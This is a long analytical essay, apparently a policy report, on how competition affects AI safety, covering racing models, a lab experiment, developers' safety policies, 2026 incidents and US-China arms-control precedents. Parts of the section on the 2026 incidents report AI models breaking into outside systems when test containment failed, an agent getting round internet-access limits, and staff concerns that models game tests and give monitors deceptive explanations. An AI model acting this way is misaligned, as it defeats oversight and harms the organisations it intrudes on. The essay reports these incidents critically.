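Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case, each team's safety is inversely proportional to the number of teams, because a team with many rivals is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its system unsafe. They find one exception, in which each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals, so adding teams can make the race safer. They advise encouraging teams to merge or work on joint projects. That would leave power in fewer hands, a drawback that the model doesn't include.

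Gan finds a similar pattern. In his main example, two developers put 11 per cent of their compute into capability research, three put in 50 per cent, and four put in 95 per cent, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two developers to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. In this example, each developer brings its own compute, and adding one doesn't raise the danger at a given speed. In another version, each extra developer does add danger. Developers may then race less hard, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

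A developer that slows down alone can reduce the risk of catastrophe, though by much less than a rule for everyone would. In Gan's model of three developers, if one almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three. The rivals slow down partly because they face less competition for the prize, whereas critics of unilateral restraint might expect them to speed up. With a smaller prize, they could speed up when a competitor slows slightly.

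In Gan's model, requiring more safety work without limiting speed also leaves a high risk of catastrophe. When every developer's safety share rises from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, developers raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, because moving faster has become less dangerous. They take that compute from serving customers, and the model leaves out the revenue they would lose, so it probably overstates the shift to research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also set the pace. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which asks companies for controls and audits but sets no speed limit, could lower the risk without slowing the race.

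Another of Gan's results conflicts with much American policy. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would speed up the whole field equally. With no race to win, each developer would take the whole danger into account and slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out. Publishing would also share discoveries with foreign rivals, which Gan's model omits, and an American government that wants a lead over China would be unlikely to welcome that.

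### When care wins customers

In all the models so far, safety work slows a developer down and a disaster hurts everyone. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) changes both assumptions and finds that competition can increase safety investment. In the paper, one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer-service chatbot. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, that agency loses reputation or pays a fine. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay to train the model to make fewer mistakes.

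An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from the others. This gives each agency a reason to invest in safety, but part of its gain is the other agencies' loss. Competing agencies therefore invest more in safety than they would if they were maximising their joint profits. With five agencies selling moderately similar products, and accidents that halve whenever safety training doubles, they do about 50 per cent more training than would maximise joint profits (author's arithmetic from Tsoy's formulas).

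That comparison is with what the firms would choose together. More competition doesn't always bring more safety, because it also reduces the firms' profits, and Tsoy shows that this can lower total investment. Frontier developers are in the position of the supplier, which has even weaker incentives. The supplier pays the full cost of its own safety work but has to bargain for fees, so its customers keep part of the benefit and it may spend too little.

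Tsoy deals with ordinary mistakes that more training data can reduce and excludes catastrophes, so his result and the racing results can both be true of the same company. A developer may work hard to stop its chatbot insulting customers, who would otherwise leave, but do too little about the danger of losing control of a future system, because its competitors would suffer just as much. Some safety work falls between these cases. Research into making agents follow instructions may pay for itself, because a business won't buy a coding agent that deletes its files, but work on dangers that no customer has yet met is less likely to.

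This suggests trying to make catastrophic risk more like a product fault, so that it harms its maker more than its rivals. Tan proposes that developers post a deposit before deploying a powerful system and lose the deposit if they deploy without independent safety certification. To align the interests of both players in his model, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each would suffer in a disaster. He admits that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

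His other proposal is to share the prize. In the numerical example above, where each player loses 100 in a disaster, his formula requires the loser to receive about 43 per cent of the winnings. Sharing the prize has the same effect as raising $L$ in the two-player game. Aschenbrenner suggests that America, if it wins, offer China a share of the benefits. This would have the same effect, but only if Beijing believed the offer before the race was over.

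### Applying the models to the United States and China

Only Tan applies his model directly to the two countries. He describes the players as sovereign states and thinks a symmetric contest between two of them is a fair picture of the US–China race. Fudenberg and Koh write about profit-maximising firms and say in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations but don't name any. Gan covers competing companies and leaves restraint between countries to a companion paper. Tsoy models firms competing in a single industry.

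The race involves several companies in each country as well as two governments. This complicates the argument that a wide lead over China would let American developers be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's caution depends on its lead over its nearest rival, and the nearest rival of a leading American company is usually another American company. A seven-month lead over China does little for safety if a domestic competitor is much closer. Washington could restrain that competitor by law, and the lead over China would then start to matter.

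A law of that kind would still not bind Chinese developers. Gan's figures allow a rough guess at the result. Suppose that two of his three developers are American and follow the common rule, while the third is Chinese and continues at full speed. The chance of catastrophe would be about 40 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if all three raced and 6 per cent if all three slowed down (author's arithmetic). It would be lower if the Chinese developer also slowed down, as it might if it were almost certain to win, but that developer would then very probably win the race. The calculation also assumes that all three have equal compute and create equal danger at a given speed. A Chinese developer with fewer chips would advance more slowly, and one that took fewer precautions would be more dangerous at any speed.

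Amodei's plan faces a harder problem when one side is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leading firm holds back while the follower runs at full speed, and both pace once the follower has caught up. Amodei wants democracies to pace while keeping the largest lead they can, which would require the follower to accept staying behind. The proofs that pacing can last don't cover that arrangement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may also refuse to wait if safety knowledge has fallen too far behind capability, because the pause would be long and the systems already built would remain dangerous throughout.

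The models may, on the other hand, overstate how much the United States would lose by slowing down, because most of them leave out anything like Chinese developers' drafting behind American ones. Gan's case of complete publication is the only one in which one developer's research directly speeds up another's, and in that case the incentive to race vanishes. Drafting is like partial, involuntary publication. An American company that knows its methods will reach China within months has less to gain from rushing to discover them, unless a lead of a few months is enough to win.

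Governments also have different goals from companies. A company in Fudenberg and Koh's model loses only its profits in a disaster, while a government loses citizens, which should make restraint easier. But a government may also care more than any company about not being dominated by a foreign power, which would make restraint harder. In the two-player game, this concern would correspond to a lower value of $L$.

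The two sides may also disagree about the size of the danger. In the game with $L$ at 60, where mutual care can last, suppose one player thinks the chance of disaster is 5 per cent whatever anyone does. That player now expects to do better by being fast whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, it expects 87.4 from being fast and 76 from being careful. If the rival is fast, it expects 76 and 64.6. The other player still believes the original figures, but it knows its rival will be fast, so it goes fast too, expecting 56 instead of 54.4. One sceptic is therefore enough to make both race, even when the other side is worried about disaster and neither regards losing as a calamity.

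## What developers have done about safety under competition

Real players may not choose as these models predict, and in the summer of 2026 researchers ran two experiments to see what they do. The other evidence is the companies' own record. It is harder to interpret, because companies choose much of what they disclose and several things changed at once in 2026, but it concerns the people who build frontier models.

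### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run an imaginary company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so players didn't know when the race would end. Races lasted nine rounds on average. The player whose company had gone further won 100 points, or 50 each in a tie. Players also received a small payment every round, which was higher for unsafe development.

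Only the winner, or both players if they tied, risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which a player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance: that people facing the 90 per cent maximum would play more safely than those facing 60 per cent, and that a person's general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict how they played. Data from 338 participants in 172 pairs supported neither prediction.

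The scoring may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe gets 59 points. A player who plays unsafe once wins the whole prize instead of half, at only a ninth of the maximum risk, and can expect about 99 points in the 90 per cent group and 103 in the 60 per cent group (author's arithmetic). Playing unsafe once is therefore almost equally rewarding in both groups. If both players play unsafe in every round, each can expect only about 7 points in the 90 per cent group and 27 in the 60 per cent group.

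The finding in the paper's title came from looking through the data afterwards. Players seem to have copied each other. When a player was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe play were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. After a round in which both had played safe, each step a player was behind also raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third.

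The result on position is statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another that leaves out players' first choices (p = 0.113). By the published coefficients, it also reverses for players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, who were slightly more likely to play unsafe again if they were ahead. The copying result is more robust, though Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting either result as causal. The experiment also can't show that competition made anyone less careful, because it had no comparison group developing without a rival.

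In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game in August with language models as the players and added races with three to five companies. They first used 41 short questions to check whether a model understood the game. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate the expected payoff. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or changing only its answer labels, could change how it played later.

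The seven models had no common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could react quite differently to the risk, to an opponent's last move or to falling behind, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Repeating the experiment with language models therefore neither confirms nor refutes the human result, and is better evidence that such models are difficult to use as stand-ins for people.

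Neither experiment establishes how states would behave. The participants chose alone, for small sums, while a government needs the support of agencies, companies and either voters or party factions. The game also leaves out the shared danger that makes an AI race frightening, because the winner's recklessness could never harm the loser.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Companies have started to account for their rivals' conduct in their own safety rules. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, voluntarily promising stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and other leading developers followed with voluntary policies of their own.

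Anthropic's first retreat was small. In its 2023 policy, the company promised to define its fourth level of danger, including tests for early warning signs, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had not published those tests when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It released the model with the stricter third-level protections because the model might help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic answered that it had revised the system in 2024 and that its current policy did contain thresholds for the fourth level.

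The third version of the policy, in February 2026, changed more. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it weakened the promise to halt work on new models if they outpaced the company's safety measures. Anthropic now promises to delay on its own only while it has a significant lead. It argued that if careful developers stop and others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. This is unusually direct evidence that racing lowers commitments to safety, since the developer itself gave competition as the reason. One can also defend the change as candour, because few people expected a company to keep a promise to stop alone, whatever its rivals did.

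GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes what replaced the old promise. Anthropic now publishes reports on its models' risks and its reasons for going ahead, which lets it say publicly that the industry's overall risk is too high while still going ahead itself. It may partly justify this by "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to that already posed by other companies' models. The reasoning is sound for a single model, since an attacker who can already buy the same help elsewhere gains little from one more seller. But every developer can use this reasoning, and each new model then looks acceptable compared with the last one.

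Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must both approve a report that relies on this argument. This requirement is a check, though perhaps not a strong one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock-market prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

OpenAI had moved in the same direction earlier. Its April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own protections stronger than the rival's. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, and OpenAI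 said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. But some dangers take time to find, and a tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's were found only two months into testing.

Anthropic has given up on stopping alone but is still open to stopping alongside other developers. In June 2026 it proposed a mechanism for leading laboratories to slow or pause frontier training together. Fudan University interpreted the proposal as having strict conditions.

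### The incidents of 2026

That summer, several developers learned that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had got into three organisations' systems. In August, Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked a company after a mistake in setting up a test gave it internet access. On 18 September, Google said Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May.

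These were mostly tests of hacking ability in which the model's containment failed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' normal cyber safeguards for its tests. Haste could lead a company to set up a test badly, but so could other causes, and the published accounts don't establish that haste was to blame. Companies also choose whether and when to disclose such incidents. Google reported the May break-ins four months later, after questions from the Wall Street Journal.

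OpenAI responded by pausing work several times. On 18 August it announced that it had suspended, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got round limits on its internet access. OpenAI then halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because its researchers had raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

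Anthropic paused some training too, though Axios says neither company is stopping altogether. Axios reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, stopped work on new product features, and moved researchers who normally do pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) to safeguards and security. A team could go back to its old job only after meeting set security criteria.

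More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. It also describes the two companies as each competing to look more careful than the other, while trying not to fall so far behind that they lose customers.

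For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people, who still thought the gap between what the models could do and what humans could control was widening dangerously fast. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some wanted training halted while others believed the problems could be fixed. They worried that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their tests, and that the most advanced models give their human monitors deceptive explanations. Some also feared that executives would put profit first. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might hold models back even at a cost, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

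### Anthropic's delay

Six days later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by then. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that didn't meet its standards, and limited the use of one model inside the company while testing continued.

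It also introduced a 14-day waiting period before a newly trained model that advances the frontier may help develop later ones, to give researchers time to examine the model before it influences its successors. Safety work is exempt. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require.

Much of Anthropic's work continued during the pause, including smaller research projects, and on 9 November the company had announced new versions of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and be using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably produce a whistleblower.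 A record of how Anthropic uses its compute between November and January would settle the question, and the company's embedded evaluators might be able to see that record.

The evaluators may not see everything, however. Mowshowitz welcomes them but writes that the companies aren't giving them the full "employee-like access" the companies promised, because intellectual property makes such access expensive and awkward.

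The delay doesn't seem to have frightened investors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company's stock-market debut. The rise is weak evidence that caution costs a company little, because Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay in its prospectus on 26 October, and one day's movement in a new share can have many causes. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly.

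Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November, and quotes a Google manager who said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". These releases mean that Anthropic slowed down without any assurance that its nearest competitors would, though they don't show that Google tested its models less. Musk endorsed pacing in September, but that is no evidence either way of how carefully his company, xAI, tests its models.

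### Competing to be careful

Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards through a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to avoid losing staff or customers. For example, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

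The record partly supports him. Other developers adopted scaling policies after Anthropic did, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators within days. Copying was also the most robust finding in the experiment with human players, who copied moves both toward safety and away from it. Similarly, the companies' policies spread in 2023, but OpenAI and Anthropic both later added exceptions for what competitors do.

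Amodei concedes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practice, and drawing its competitors into both. He believes the best practice is still far from good enough, in which case the improvement doesn't justify the faster race to superintelligence. He also doubts that required risk reports would constrain a company determined to evade them, and names xAI and Meta as companies that could.

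### What companies spend on safety

The published figures are not enough to establish what share of its staff, money and compute each developer gives to safety, or whether that share falls when competition tightens. Knowing both would settle much of the question of how competition affects developers' safety work.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to its prospectus as reported in the Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That total covers serving customers and all kinds of research, so it doesn't show how much went to safety. Safety spending would have nearly quadrupled if its share of the total had stayed the same, and nearly doubled even if that share had halved.

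OpenAI made the clearest promise to set aside a share of its computing power for safety. In July 2023 it pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligence. People familiar with the team later told reporters that the team never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. Outsiders could not have checked the pledge while the team existed, because OpenAI did not publish how it divided its chips.

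Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. The transfers take scarce people away from making the next model stronger. Adding these figures to the 150 engineers who moved in the summer could overstate the total, because some people may appear in both counts and those 150 could return to their old jobs.

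Much of the transferred people's work is on security. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The large number may reflect diligence, poor security at the start, or the speed at which AI now finds flaws. Protecting model weights makes the world safer if it keeps dangerous models away from criminals and hostile states. It also protects the company's most valuable property and the American lead. A race with China gives developers more reason to do this work, so security budgets could rise even if racing lowers safety investment elsewhere. Work on alignment, or on slowing the use of models that seem untrustworthy, brings no such advantage over a rival.

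The boundary between safety work and capability work is even harder to draw when a company counts capability as a kind of safety. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Anthropic argues in its prospectus that it must make AI more powerful in order to make it safer. The argument has some merit, since today's models are more useful for safety research than those of 2023 were. But almost any training run would count as safety work under that definition, so nobody could use a figure based on it to distinguish a cautious developer from a reckless one.

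### Chinese developers

The American government's tests of DeepSeek's R1-0528 suggest that Chinese developers put weaker safeguards on the models they release than American developers do. Safeguards were also barely an obstacle in the British cyber tests of July 2026. Few of the leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluations by 2025.

These tests measure how a finished model responds to dangerous requests, not how carefully its developer trained it or how well the company would notice a model misbehaving internally. Most of the Chinese models that the institutes tested are open-weight, which gives their developers less reason to spend much on refusals, since users can remove them, and more reason to test for dangerous abilities before release. Published evaluations would show whether developers had done this testing, so the shortage of them matters most for open-weight models.

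Since 2023, Chinese law has required companies to file a security assessment with the government before they offer a chatbot to the public, and much of the assessment concerns forbidden political content. A Chinese company may therefore do a lot of work it calls safety without doing much about cyberattacks or loss of control.

This evidence doesn't establish that the experiment's result holds between countries, with the side that is behind cutting corners to catch up. Chinese developers are behind, and they compete with one another on price and speed, but they differ from American developers in too many other ways to isolate the effect of being behind. They have fewer chips, so they give up more when they use some for testing, and they answer to different laws. The comparison also doesn't make American developers look especially careful. All four companies in KTVU's list of break-ins are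 American, though a list like that depends on companies admitting what happened.

### Which race, and whose lead

Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. It could use up a larger share of a lead over another American company, nearly half if "a few months" means three (author's arithmetic).

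Other evidence also indicates that most of the everyday pressure on developers is commercial. The Financial Times report on the cuts to OpenAI's testing time described the company as racing against Meta, Google and xAI. Fortune writes about customers leaving for a competitor. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve themselves, and that any pacing of development that goes further than embedded evaluators has to cover the whole industry.

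China becomes a factor when developers consider whether to stop altogether. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first, and he doesn't give competition from OpenAI as a reason. So the geopolitical race seems to limit how much American developers are willing to slow down, and the commercial race influences how much they slow down within that limit. The two are hard to separate completely, because a company that is worried about Google can cite China in public, and the lobbying described earlier gives reason to suspect that some do.

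OpenAI provides the best support for the claim that a larger lead allows more safety work. In late 2022 it had finished GPT-4 and had no close competitor, and it spent about six months testing the model. By April 2025 it had several close competitors, and it gave testers only days. The lead over China had also shrunk by then, since DeepSeek had released R1 that January, so the timing alone doesn't show whether that mattered or the loss of OpenAI's lead over other US developers did. OpenAI was also releasing models more often, which would have shortened the tests in any case.

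Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure the technology was safe. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became a household name, and Claude came out the following March. The episode gives companies reason to think they may not regain a lead they give up for safety.

The events of 2026 fit the claim less well. The measured American lead over China was still close to its usual seven months in the first half of the year. Yet Anthropic loosened its policy in February, and by August both it and OpenAI were suspending training. A change in the lead can't easily explain such a large shift. The July attack, the other break-ins and protests by the companies' employees explain it better. OpenAI in particular stopped because things had gone wrong, not because its lead allowed it to.

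A LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, suggests that the US lead over China played a part in Anthropic's delay in the autumn. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI worry less about China now that distillation has become harder and Chinese companies have begun to fall behind. The gap may have reached nine months late in the year. He also notes that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic's delay, which would have made the delay less risky for Anthropic's position against US competitors too. Both explanations are plausible, and either would lead to the same behaviour.

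Anthropic has used little of its lead to slow down. Its evaluators at METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. Anthropic has postponed only one stage of training, but even a company that stopped all work for six weeks would, at double speed, make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92 (author's arithmetic).

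## Whether China would match restraint, and whether it could be checked

Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks without asking China to do anything in return. A year's delay would use up the whole American lead unless Chinese progress slowed too. How long American developers can delay therefore depends on how China would respond, and on whether outsiders could tell what it was doing. No two governments have yet jointly restrained frontier AI, so the evidence comes from efforts to limit older weapons and from promises China has made on other subjects.

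### Three Cold War precedents

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking Moscow for anything in return, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), a history of the decision, shows that officials thought the weapons unreliable and of little use to a country with nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. At about the same time it started a huge new programme and hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made drugs and vaccines.

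In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected a leak, but they learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

The Soviet Union didn't match American restraint, even after signing a treaty. But it gained no known military advantage by cheating, because American nuclear weapons deterred a biological attack. Its leaders may also have thought they were only keeping up with the United States. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

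Frontier AI differs from biological weapons mainly in its value. Nixon gave up weapons his government hardly wanted, whereas a country that slowed AI would give up a great deal, and a rival that cheated could gain a large advantage. Cheating could be hidden in a similar way, since a commercial data centre can train a military model much as a vaccine plant can make biological weapons.

The moratorium on nuclear tests went better at first. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests. The United States and Britain completed their own and stopped at the end of October, when talks on a permanent ban began in Geneva. Two more Soviet tests followed in early November. After that, none of the three countries announced or visibly carried out a test for almost three years, although they had no treaty and no inspectors. (Los Alamos, the American weapons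 laboratory, did run secret experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which one of its reports disclosed in 1987.)

The moratorium rested on loose promises. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he said he would give notice first. Moscow said it wouldn't test unless the West did, and France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. During the Berlin crisis of August 1961, Nikita Khrushchev announced that Soviet tests would resume. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 in about two months, a pace that required long secret preparation. The United States tested underground within about two weeks of the Soviet resumption but didn't begin a full series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

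President Kennedy vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium" on nuclear tests, and said a free society couldn't keep its best scientists waiting for experiments that might never happen. Yet in June 1963 he promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect a breach from outside. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections.

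Restraint without a treaty can therefore last for years, but the side that secretly prepares to end it gains several months. American AI companies could resume more easily than Kennedy's laboratories could, because serving customers and doing safety research would keep their chips and staff busy. But they would find it harder to tell that the other side had resumed, because a training run may stay secret until the model comes out, or longer, while a large nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is hard to miss.

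The "missile gap" shows that a country may keep arming even after it learns that its fears were exaggerated. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed it was also pulling ahead in long-range missiles. Khrushchev's boasts encouraged that belief, and Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. A US intelligence estimate of February 1960, since declassified, predicted that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. In September 1961, using photographs from new spy satellites, analysts cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four. Kennedy's government still expanded its forces, eventually to 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own over the rest of the decade.

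A government that overestimates its rival will see any pause as dangerous. Today's gap in AI is easier to measure, but only while Chinese developers keep releasing their best models. Beijing already has to guess how capable unreleased American models are.

### The argument that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that any agreement would bind only the United States. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They write that American courts and officials would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese developers ignored it. In their view, China has treated trade agreements this way for years, gaining access to foreign markets while protecting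 its own. Because China is behind, it would also gain from any rule that slowed everyone else.

They add that inspection doesn't work well for AI, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They want the US instead to deny China the inputs, including chips, chipmaking tools, software and rented computing, and to go as fast as possible. They cite independent estimates that these controls will lose half their force in five to ten years.

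Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples are Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. By their own account, other governments knew that Germany was breaking the treaty but lacked the will to act, so the failure was in enforcement rather than detection. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty on a vast scale, but under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, it and the United States destroyed almost 2,700 missiles while each country's inspectors watched the other. Dodge and Hochberg also say that arms control limited what the United States could learn about Soviet weapons, but those inspections let it learn more.

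China's own record is more relevant, and it is also mixed. In September 2015, under threat of American sanctions, Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye reported the next year that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, though the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were saying that China was well outside the agreement's terms. China finished a series of nuclear tests in July 1996, signed the test ban treaty that year and has announced no test since. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and Washington has accused China of small secret tests.

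These cases suggest that China keeps some commitments while it sees a benefit or fears a penalty, which favors short agreements with clear consequences. They don't support the claim that China always cheats. American law is a weaker guarantee than Dodge and Hochberg imply, since a president can leave an agreement, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying.

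Dodge and Hochberg also say that China strongly prefers AI arms control because it intends to cheat. If so, it is odd that Beijing rejected a slowdown in September 2026, even one tied to tighter chip controls. Their own policy depends on some of the monitoring they consider hopeless. To deny China "the chips already in the wild", American officials would have to know where those chips are and who is using them, which is much of what an arms inspector would need to know.

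The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from around mid-2025, replies that global guardrails can't work without China and that rivals who don't talk are more likely to misjudge each other. It also blames chip controls for blocking progress on safety. But in the autumn of 2026 the two governments agreed to talk while Washington was tightening the controls, which partly contradicts that claim.

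### What the two governments have agreed

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue just before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. It was the first of a new series, since Biden administration officials had discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. When the visit ended, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

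The two governments described the talks slightly differently. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* quotes the White House as calling them the "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" seventh of eight items. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but China's Foreign Ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

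Neither government said it had agreed to a slower pace. Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke of jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

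The next exchange was due in November. On 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

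The known results of the talks between Trump and Xi were announced orally. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the leaders agreed that AI shouldn't launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

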